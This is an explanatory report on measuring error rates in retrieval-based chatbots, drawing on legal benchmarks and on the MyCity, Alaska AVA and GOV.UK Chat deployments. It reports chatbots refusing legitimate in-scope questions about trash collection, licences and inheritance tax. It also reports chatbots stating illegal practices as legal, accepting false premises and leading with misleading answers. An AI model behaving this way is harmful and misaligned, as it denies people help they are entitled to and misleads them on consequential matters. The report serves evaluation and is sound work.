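To grade an answer closely, researchers split it into claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. "Faulty items have a 60-day limit, which starts at delivery" contains two. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are wrong. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one wrong claim, and it is usually much higher because a long answer has many chances to go wrong. If each claim has the same probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with a probability of

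1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

One of Das and colleagues' systems used BM25 keyword search and GPT-5 to answer questions about EU data protection law. It made about 18 claims per answer, and 1.5% of the claims were wrong. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers (1 − 0.985¹⁸) would contain at least one. The measured rate was 20.1%, a little lower because the errors clustered. Of 149 answers, 119 had no error, 15 had one and 15 had two or more.

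An older model, Mixtral, paired with an embedding search, got 4.7% of its claims wrong, about three times the GPT-5 system's rate. But it made only six claims per answer, and 21.5% of its answers contained an error. A vendor could truthfully say that the GPT-5 system has a third of the Mixtral system's error rate, or practically the same rate, depending on whether it counts wrong claims or answers containing an error.

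Shortening answers is an easy way to reduce the share of answers that contain an error. At an error rate of 1.5% per claim, an answer with five claims has only a 7% chance of containing an error. But a shorter answer may omit the exception the customer needed.

The answer-level error rate is usually more useful to an organization because customers act on the whole answer. But it counts a minor error in a background detail as heavily as a wrong deadline. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose grading only the claims that could plausibly change what a user does. Under their proposal, an answer to a high-risk question that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law would get no credit for how it handled the question, even if the rest was good.

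### What counts as an error

A claim is contradicted when it conflicts with the source, and unsupported when the source neither confirms it nor rules it out. Suppose the answer about the kettle adds that refunds arrive within five days. If the shop's policy is 14 days, it contradicts the claim. If the policy doesn't cover timing, the claim is unsupported but might well be true. Counting both kinds should give a higher rate than counting contradictions alone.

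Some studies count only invented sources. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), the comparison of ChatGPT models mentioned earlier, counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number. Without retrieval, GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. If those errors were independent, about half of all documents with ten citations would contain at least one. The definition excludes real cases cited for claims they don't support, so Liu and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound.

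Taranukhin and Shwartz give an example of a bad answer that could pass even a careful citation check. A person who has lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system could accurately cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next clause gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who gets the 30-day answer on day 40 may give up an appeal they could still bring.

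A system's accuracy rate also depends on whether it includes declined questions. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions it was asked to answer from memory on Google's FACTS benchmark. It correctly answered 64.3% of the questions it attempted, which came to 55.7% of all the questions.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

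The best-known error rates for RAG, 17% to 33%, come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested three commercial products in the spring of 2024. The tests were meant to check claims such as LexisNexis's promise to lawyers of "hallucination-free" linked citations and a Thomson Reuters executive's statement that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero".

The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before running any, so that they couldn't later keep only the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 were based on a mistake about the law. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who hadn't seen the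 first grades, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support the point. Refusals counted as incomplete, and so did correct answers that gave no source for their main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 1 in 6 | 219 words |
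| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 | 175 words |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar overall hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to only about 38 in every 100 questions. Nearly half of those answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's rate is high partly because its answers are longer.

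All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, although the products also differed from plain GPT-4 in other ways. The grading was lenient in one respect, because accurate answers to only part of a question still counted as correct.

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers and identify what caused many of the errors. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had more than one cause.

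| Cause | Example | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | A question about the "moral wrong" doctrine brought up a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated term | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source doesn't apply | A question about bankruptcy deadlines got a case about tax court deadlines | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | The answer attributed to a court what the court had only described a company as doing | 28% | 61% | 49% |
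| Agreeing with the user's mistake | The answer explained a judge's dissent in a case where she had joined the majority | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Two organizations whose systems have the same error rate may therefore need different fixes. A better search engine would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, which often retrieved useful documents but generated wrong answers from them.

In numerous cases, Westlaw's answers repeated a point from an overruled decision without citing the decision. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the statement first and then suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law. If so, a safety feature removed the citations from the statements that lawyers most needed to check.

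### What the vendors and critics objected to

The first version of the study, in May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's general research tool. It compared LexisNexis's main product with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of how-to guides and templates. The legal technology site LawNext reported criticism that the two products weren't comparable, and Thomson Reuters said that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to it.

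Thomson Reuters then provided access to the Westlaw tool, which gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated nearly twice as often. The difference in accuracy showed that the critics were right to call the first comparison unfair.

A second dispute was about the word "hallucination". The Thomson Reuters executive had been talking mainly about made-up cases and statutes, and LexisNexis promised only that its links led to real documents. That promise could be true and still not help users much. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case with an opinion by another judge. They point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be "hallucination-free" by this standard.

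LexisNexis told LawNext that its own analysis had found a much lower error rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April, after the researchers had finished testing its product. The researchers' results are for 2024 software and don't establish the error rates of the products lawyers use now.

The questions may also have been harder than a lawyer's usual ones, as Magesh and colleagues accept. They meant to find out whether RAG had solved the problem, and only the vendors know what lawyers ask. Trick questions weren't responsible for the result, though, since the tools were most accurate on questions with a mistaken premise and hallucination rates stayed high on general research. The study is good evidence against the advertising of the time, but a law firm can't use it to predict how many of its searches will go wrong.

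### The same systems on two sets of questions

The Stanford researchers had to test finished products from the outside. Das and colleagues built their own systems, pairing two search methods (BM25 and an embedding model called E5) with four language models, so they could see the effect of each part. Their earlier paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), describes the test. GPT-4 wrote 149 questions in English on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code, along with reference answers. A legal expert checked all 317 questions and their answers. Software then split each system's answers into claims and graded each claim.

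To check whether the results held for new questions, the researchers had another legal expert write 142 of them, half on each law, and tested six of the eight systems on them. The table gives the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| System | GDPR, GPT-4's questions | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, GPT-4's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
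| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 25.4% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 33.8% |

Das and colleagues conclude that the ranking of systems was consistent. That is fair for Llama, which did badly nearly everywhere, but not for the top of the ranking. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest error rate on GPT-4's civil code questions, but its error rate quadrupled on the expert's questions, where it did no better than one of the Llama systems. With 71 questions in the expert's set, chance could move the result by about 11 percentage points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the increase.

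The cause is unclear. Questions that a model writes from a legal text probably borrow the text's vocabulary, which makes keyword search easier. But BM25 with GPT-4 used the same search and did better on the expert's questions than on the model-written ones. GPT-5 also wrote longer answers than GPT-4, with 4.9 claims each against 2.7, but length is only part of the reason because GPT-5's claim-level rate was also higher, at 11.8% against 3.1%.

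Many organizations test a chatbot by having a language model generate questions from their help pages, which is quick and cheap. An organization that tested this way on the civil code would have chosen BM25 with GPT-5 and ended up with about four times the error rate of the best alternative.

### What the grading software missed

These rates depend on a narrow definition of hallucination. Das and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supported it. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, 49.6% of claims matched the reference answer, 48.9% matched only the retrieved text, and 1.5% matched neither. The second group must include plenty of accurate extra detail, given how much GPT-5 wrote. It would also include any rule that the model copied faithfully but applied to the wrong situation, such as a 30-day limit for a faulty kettle. The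 20.1% figure could therefore understate the share of misleading answers.

Das and colleagues also report a stricter measure that counts only contradicted claims. It lowers the share of bad answers for E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR from 36.2% to 5.3%, which suggests that the model mostly added unsupported material and rarely contradicted the law. But on the civil code, it raises the share for BM25 with GPT-5 from 8.3% to 16.6%. If contradictions were a subset of hallucinations, they couldn't outnumber them, so the two measures evidently don't cover the same claims, and subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

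The contradiction figures are unreliable because the checking software often mislabeled claims. When the researchers compared its labels with an expert's, it had found one of the seven real contradictions among the GDPR claims, and only about one in 38 of the claims it flagged as contradictions was real. On the civil code, it found eight of 24. It was better at recognizing unsupported claims, but the expert still disagreed with about a third of its "unsupported" labels on the GDPR and nearly half on the civil code. An organization that buys automatic grading should have a person regrade a sample before relying on the score.

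The models are also old, and the newest was GPT-5. Newer models would probably do better overall, but the results give no reason to think that the choice of questions would matter less.

### Questions with a false premise

Some questions assume something untrue. A customer might ask "Why doesn't your 90-day guarantee cover kettles?" when the shop has never offered a 90-day guarantee. A good answer has to correct the customer first, but the search will return pages about refunds and faults, and the model may use them to make up a reason. Retrieval doesn't help much here because a help page rarely lists the guarantees a shop doesn't offer.

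One of Das and colleagues' test questions asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did.

GPT-4's set contained only 13 false-premise questions, too few to conclude much from. BM25 with GPT-5 made no errors on the five about the civil code. It got 32% of false-premise questions wrong on the expert's larger set, and a system with that true error rate would still get all five right about one time in seven. All six systems did worst on false premises in the expert's GDPR questions, but only two did on the civil code.

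The Stanford study found almost the opposite, with accuracy highest on false-premise questions. Perhaps its false premises were easier to spot. One question asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight before it reaches someone's solar panels, which is much less plausible than a registry requirement in a data protection law. Systems also differed on the same question. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. LawNext reports that Westlaw's tool corrected the premise when a law firm's head of knowledge services asked it that question.

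Newer models have done well on a simpler version of this test, in which they must notice that a figure is missing from the supplied document rather than that a whole legal duty doesn't exist. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it worked as an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable.

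An organization can write its own false-premise questions by taking real ones and changing a fact, such as the length of a guarantee. The grader should pass an answer only if it corrects the mistake or hands the question to someone who can.

### When the model always gets the right document

Several public benchmarks skip retrieval and give the model the document it needs. Vectara, which sells RAG software, runs a leaderboard on which models are asked to summarize articles using only the information in them. Its own detection software scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate but publishes the answer rate beside it.

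In late 2025, Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Hallucination rates rose, and they were highest on long and complex texts. A model's general ability was a poor guide to how closely it would stick to a text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. One possible explanation is that stronger models add more inferences of their own, which the instructions forbid.

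On FACTS, models scored between 62% and 74% at launch for staying faithful to supplied documents, according to Hacks/Hackers. Treating the rest as errors gives error rates of 26% to 38%, several times as high as most of the Vectara figures above. The two benchmarks used different tasks and graders, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong.

A deployed system will usually do worse than its model does on these tests, because its search sometimes fails. Suppose the shop's search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model answers 95% of those correctly. If it gets all the remaining questions wrong, the system's error rate is 14.5%, compared with the model's 5% on the benchmark. If the model abstains whenever the passage is missing, only 4.5% of customers get a wrong answer, but 10% get no answer.

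No published error rate can therefore replace an organization's own measurement. The medical experts in the previous section found factual errors in 38% of GPT-4o's answers with retrieval, but that figure, like the legal ones, depends on the questions, documents and graders used. The most useful test set is a random sample of real customers' questions, in their own words. Someone who knows the policy should grade each whole answer, recording separately whether it was wrong, left out something essential or declined to answer.

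The sample also has to be large enough. A system that answers 100 questions without an error could still have a true error rate of about 3%, because a system with that rate would have roughly a one in 20 chance of a perfect score. Ruling out a 1% error rate with the same confidence takes about 300 questions without an error.

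## What happened when organizations put these systems in front of the public?

New York City, Alaska's courts and the UK government have each launched a chatbot meant to answer from official text. New York's gave wrong and inconsistent answers for more than two years before the city took it down. Alaska's took over a year to build instead of three months, and it does less than the court had hoped. The UK government tested its chatbot on more than 10,000 people, but outside testers found serious mistakes in its answers around the time of the launch.

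### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in the fall of 2023, promising them trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, the city's commissioner for small business services mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds led to a lawsuit, and said, "That can't happen to government." That same month, reporters asked the city's chatbot whether employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, whether businesses could refuse cash, and whether landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It answered yes each time, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. All three are illegal, with rare exceptions for landlords.

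The city then added a warning on the chatbot's page telling users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. A warning on a web page does not affect a model's answers unless someone also adds it to the model's instructions.

In March 2025, the city extended the chatbot to general questions about city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) describes how, by that summer, the chatbot was also refusing questions it should have answered. It told users who asked about trash collection, business licenses or cash assistance that its knowledge was limited to city government topics. All three are city government topics, so a business owner who got this reply might reasonably conclude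 that the city has no rules on trash.

The auditors asked about business trash disposal twice in the same words, and got a refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second. They got nothing useful when they entered "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but got a full reply when they moved "kid" to the end. They were concerned that this would particularly disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

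The city's technology office replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded, not the larger number users had asked. Dividing by all the questions gave an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "Room for Improvement".

The auditors and the office also drew opposite conclusions from users' ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 gave a rating, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative, while the office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200. The office in effect counted everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, while the auditors relied on the few who gave one, who may have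 been unusually annoyed. Neither figure is an error rate; to get one, the city would have had to grade a random sample of answers.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. The city had removed it by February 4, 2026, 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice. The chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build.

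### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's court system wanted a chatbot to guide people through probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property, much as its helpline staff guide people through family law. It planned to finish the chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), in three months, but the work took well over a year, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026).

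AVA is a RAG system based on the court's own material, as Thomson Reuters describes it, and its designers didn't want it to use anything else. But when the team asked it where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, which has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, said that the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used. (It also had to remove AVA's condolences, because grieving users were tired of hearing them.)

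The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Staff put each one to AVA and judged the answer, and LawDroid, the company that built the chatbot, used the results to improve it. Running and grading all 91 took too long. After several rounds, the team cut the set to 15 questions, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, or 16, according to NBC News. The shorter list included questions that AVA had previously got wrong, complicated questions, and common basic ones.

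Fifteen questions are enough to check whether an old mistake has returned after a change of model, but far too few to measure an error rate. A system that gets 18% of questions wrong would answer 15 random ones correctly about one time in 20. Even the full set of 91 would have become less informative over time, because LawDroid had been improving AVA's answers to those same questions.

Running 20 questions cost about 11 cents under one setup, so most of the expense is probably people's time. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, called the work "so very labor-intensive". She had wanted AVA to help callers the way the court's staff do, but gave up that goal because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

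The Alaska Court System's Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) launched in January 2026. *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that AVA can explain probate procedures and identify forms, but can't tell users what to do in their case or review a completed form. Each answer links to the court's web pages so that users can double-check it. Because of this narrower scope, staff have fewer pages to keep current and fewer kinds of question to test. However, grieving relatives have to work out which procedure applies, which may be what they most need help with.

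### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

The UK's Government Digital Service began work on GOV.UK Chat in 2023 and had a much larger subject to cover. Its answers can draw on guidance about tax, benefits, visas, driving and almost anything else the government publishes for the public. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and a 2025 transparency record from the technology department, DSIT, describe how it works:

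1. Ordinary software checks the question for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any.
2. A language model sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or something that guidance can answer, and selects a response strategy from a fixed set. Another check blocks inappropriate questions.
3. A search by meaning looks through about 700,000 passages from roughly 100,000 pages. The software then adjusts the ranking to favor more current and relevant types of document.
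4. A language model writes an answer from the passages it receives, with instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer.
5. A language model checks the draft for personal advice, tone and quality. The user sees the answer, with links to its sources, only if it passes.

The developers also split pages at their headings instead of at a fixed length, and keep the headings with each passage. This should make it less likely that a rule and its exception end up in different passages.

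The first step uses fixed rules, but the later checks rely on a model's judgment, so they can block a good answer or pass a bad one. In the pilots, they stopped all 508 attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate reply. An ordinary wrong answer about tax is harder to catch because its tone and subject don't look suspicious.

### What 90% accuracy means

In the first of GOV.UK Chat's two public pilots, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The developers credit both their own changes and better models.

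Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. This test is stricter than checking whether each sentence matches a source, and the 30-day answer to the kettle question would fail it.

The system answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% figure applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12 get none. The answer rate had been a problem in the web pilot because people phrased questions in ways the system couldn't interpret confidently. The developers later enabled it to ask users what they mean.

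The other results are less reliable. The developers report that 73% of surveyed users found the app useful and 64% were satisfied, but these percentages seem to come from only 45 responses.

GOV.UK Chat became available in the app on March 26, 2026, without publicity, and launched officially on May 14. In the seven weeks between, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If all the questions were within the system's scope, the pilot's error rate implies about 1,300 inaccurate or incomplete answers. Many would have been harmless, but an average across all topics can't show how many.

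### What outside testers found

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the GOV.UK chatbot common tax questions in May 2026 and published some of the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

| Question | Answer | LITRG's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do I need to do a tax return for £5,000 of bank interest? | The amount is below the £10,000 limit for savings income, but other factors may require a return | Comprehensive and useful |
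| Is capital gains tax due if I give a house to my sister? | No | Wrong |
| My pension is £33,000. Do I have to give back my winter fuel payment? | No, but check whether your income is over the threshold | Partly correct but potentially misleading |

Capital gains tax is a tax on the increase in an asset's value, and UK law generally treats a gift as a sale at the market price. Someone who bought a second home for £150,000 and gives it to their sister when it is worth £250,000 may therefore owe tax on a gain of £100,000, even though they received no money. If they relied on the chatbot's answer, they might learn this only after giving the house away.

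The winter fuel answer depends on the user's other income, which the user didn't mention. The £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, so a pensioner with £33,000 from a pension and £3,000 in rent would be over it. A scripted flow would have asked about other income before answering. The chatbot began with "No" and put the condition later, where a user who already has the answer they wanted may not read it.

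LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90%, but acknowledges that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Its results are consistent with a system that performs well on average and worse on tax, though they can't show how much worse.

In its own tests, the consumer group Which? asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax and got a refusal each time, even after rewording the question. Once, the chatbot replied that its response had failed the content guidelines. The designers may have intended these refusals, since the system isn't supposed to give advice, but people with money to pass on will find them frustrating.

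The chatbot's answer on rental income gave the right allowance and reporting limits, but left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses. It also didn't mention a new digital reporting scheme that some landlords have to use. When the tester asked about the scheme directly, the chatbot explained it in detail, so the guidance was available to it, but only someone who knew about the scheme would have thought to ask.

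Both groups advise users to check the linked pages, as the government does, but this relies on users believing that the answer could be wrong. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some people in earlier tests thought the chatbot couldn't be inaccurate because its information came from GOV.UK. Others expected to spot any mistakes themselves. The designers now explain the risks when people first open the chatbot, but few people could tell from reading the answer about the house that it was wrong.

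Outside tests also go out of date. The US government launched a chatbot on September 29, 2026, and its answers to some political questions had changed within days, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

### Compared with what?

Marz said that AVA needed to be "100% accurate" because people could suffer harm by acting on a wrong answer. That risk is a good reason to fix every error, but perfect accuracy is too strict a condition for launch because no source of help, including Marz's own staff, can meet it.

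For GOV.UK Chat, the most obvious alternative is the website's search box. DSIT states that the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing the site but only "comparable to using GOV.UK Search". Users found the chatbot a better starting point for exploring a topic, because it combines several pages. On this evidence, it had no clear advantage in speed or ease over search, which can't invent rules.

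Speed and ease don't show whether the chatbot or the official pages lead more people to the right conclusion, though. The chatbot might, since people misread official pages too.

Many people would ask a general-purpose chatbot instead. The Open Data Institute tested such models on more than 22,000 computer-generated questions based on GOV.UK guidance and found them generally accurate, with a "long tail" of answers that were significantly wrong. One model described a grant as available to a pregnant woman in Scotland, where it isn't offered. Instructing models to be more concise made them less accurate. The GOV.UK developers say their system scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. It is probably an improvement for people who would otherwise have asked one of those assistants, and it always links to the official page.

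The government hopes that the chatbot will relieve its helplines, which receive more than 100,000 calls a day, so a telephone adviser is another fair comparison. HMRC, the UK tax authority, reports that it answered 85.0% of callers who wanted an adviser in the last quarter of 2025, and that such callers waited just under 14 minutes on average in the previous quarter. The chatbot's pilot version took 10.7 seconds to answer. In interviews for HMRC's *Agents, Small and Mid-Sized Businesses Customer Survey 2025*, customers complained that advisers' knowledge was inconsistent.

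The best figures on how often advisers are wrong come from TIGTA, the US tax agency's watchdog. For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), its auditors listened to recorded calls. For *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026), they visited tax offices unannounced and asked one of three questions about tax law.

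| Source of help | What the testers graded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Answers on all topics, including incomplete ones | 10% |
| US tax agency, by phone | 200 calls, mostly about people's own accounts | 7% gave inaccurate information |
| US tax agency, in person | 61 visits with a question on tax law | 46% gave a wrong answer |

The two American figures are far apart partly because they cover different kinds of question. One question, about a refund that had gone toward a spouse's old debt, accounted for 20 of the 28 wrong answers given in person. The office visits also weren't a representative sample. The table therefore can't show whether GOV.UK Chat is better or worse than an adviser, but it shows that human advice can't be assumed to be reliable.

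The American offices also had a rule system that could have prevented many of these errors. To answer tax law questions, staff must use a tool that gives the answer after they work through a series of questions about the taxpayer's situation, but they didn't always use it. Managers said some staff had tried to answer questions beyond their training. The auditors treated the tool's answers as correct, so the test doesn't measure how often the tool itself is wrong.

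Unlike GOV.UK Chat, an adviser can look up a caller's records, and a good one will ask about other income before answering a question about a pension. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their details, but the chatbot couldn't transfer them. However, the 15% of callers who don't get through to an adviser may get no answer without the chatbot.

A fair trial would ask the chatbot, advisers and people using the search box the same realistic questions, and have the same experts grade the results without knowing the source of each one.

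### What incident databases leave out

Three chatbots are too few to show how often such systems fail. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI, mostly from the news, and includes the NBC News report on AVA. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 (*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026), and its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). A separate monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards. The totals differ mainly because the two projects collect and count reports differently.

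A failure rate requires the number of uses, which neither total includes. Suppose one chatbot has ten reported incidents in a million conversations and another has two in 10,000. The second fails 20 times as often, despite having a fifth as many incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's products have so many users that it would probably rank high even if they were unusually safe.

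The databases also miss most failures that don't attract attention. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters a case must pass to be recorded. Someone has to recognize that AI caused the harm, the case has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, only one in 16 would be recorded. Someone who gave away a house on a chatbot's bad advice, for example, might not connect that advice with a tax bill that arrived a year later.

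Dramatic new failures are the most likely to enter the databases, especially if they affect English speakers who complain publicly. This makes the databases a poor way to compare rule systems with generative models. A journalist will write about a chatbot that recommends breaking the law, but hardly anyone reports a scripted menu that keeps returning a customer to the same options, or thinks of it as an AI failure. A simple count of incidents also ignores scale, so it would give the whole Robodebt scheme no more weight than one bad reply.

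Trends are just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that reports increase when AI gets more public attention, but that each failure attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. It holds that underreporting is probably the stronger effect. The database's editors also add older cases in batches, so a sudden rise may only mean that they have worked through a backlog.

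Many reports don't identify the type of system either. The NBC News article mentions that AVA had a "knowledge base" but not that it used retrieval. News reports describe MyCity as a chatbot powered by Microsoft's AI service. An organization choosing between search and RAG needs to know whether a wrong answer came from a bad search or from the model ignoring a good page, and that description doesn't show which.

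Individual records are still useful because they can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened. An organization can turn MyCity's answer about tips into a test question for its own chatbot without knowing how often MyCity made such mistakes. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) similarly compares documented cases in the database without making claims about all incidents.

### False citations in court

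Court filings are a more complete record, because opposing lawyers and judges have a reason to check the citations and rulings are public. Demir reports that the tracker of AI hallucinations in court mentioned earlier listed 2,203 matters by October 2026, of which 1,264 were from that year, more than from all previous years combined.

About 42% of the matters involved a real authority cited for something it didn't support. Retrieval doesn't prevent this error. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

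The tracker can't show whether AI has become less reliable, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. The number of recorded cases could rise because more people use AI, because courts check more carefully or because models make more errors. The tracker can also seldom be used to compare tools, since readers can't tell from a false citation which software produced it.

The organizations that run these systems hold most of the missing numbers. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using their internal audit data, including near misses, which are failures that someone caught before they did harm. GOV.UK Chat keeps its questions and answers for 12 months, so its developers can grade a sample and calculate an error rate for each topic. Such records are useful only if the grading is accurate. New York's own report on MyCity for August 2025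 listed no inconsistent responses, but the auditors found one by asking the same question twice.

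## Can a model handle the language while rules make the decision?

When a tester asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on giving a house to a sister, the system had to interpret an ordinary sentence and then apply the rule on gifts. A hybrid system splits these jobs between a language model and fixed rules, and organizations can arrange the split in at least four ways.

| Design | What the language model does | What fixed software does | Main remaining risk |
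|---|---|---|---|
| Fact extraction | Turns a user's message into facts, such as dates and yes/no answers | Applies rules to those facts and decides | The model records a wrong fact |
| Rule drafting | Turns a written policy into draft rules before anyone uses the system | Runs the rules once people have checked them | The checkers miss a misreading |
| Action check | Proposes an action, such as sending an email | Permits the action, blocks it or asks a person | The check lets through something harmful |
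| Routing | Answers low-risk questions | Sends risky questions to a scripted answer | The router underestimates the risk |

An organization can use a model both to draft rules and to extract facts. For example, the model might draft the refund rules in January and extract facts from customers' messages for the rest of the year.

### One refund, from message to decision

Suppose the shop uses fact extraction, and a customer writes, "I ordered a kettle nine weeks ago. It took ten days to turn up, and now there's a puddle every morning. Can I send it back?" The shop still refunds faulty items for 60 days after delivery and everything else for 30 days.

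1. The shop's software gives the model a form with the fields that the rules need, which are the delivery date and whether the item is faulty. Each field accepts only certain values, including "unknown".
2. The model fills in the form from the message. It should record that the kettle is faulty and arrived 53 days ago.
3. Ordinary software checks the form and asks the customer about any field marked "unknown".
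4. A rule engine, the software that runs the rules, compares 53 with 60 and returns "eligible".
5. A template puts the result into a sentence. A model could do this more gracefully, but it might add a condition that doesn't exist.

Errors are most likely in step 2. The message gives the order date but not the delivery date, which the model has to work out. If the model enters nine weeks, the engine compares 63 days with the 60-day limit and refuses the refund. If the model doesn't treat a puddle as a fault, the engine compares 53 days with the 30-day limit and also refuses. In both cases the rules and arithmetic are correct and the log shows how the decision was reached, but the decision is wrong. Another customer with the same kettle and dates might get a refund because they worded the message differently.

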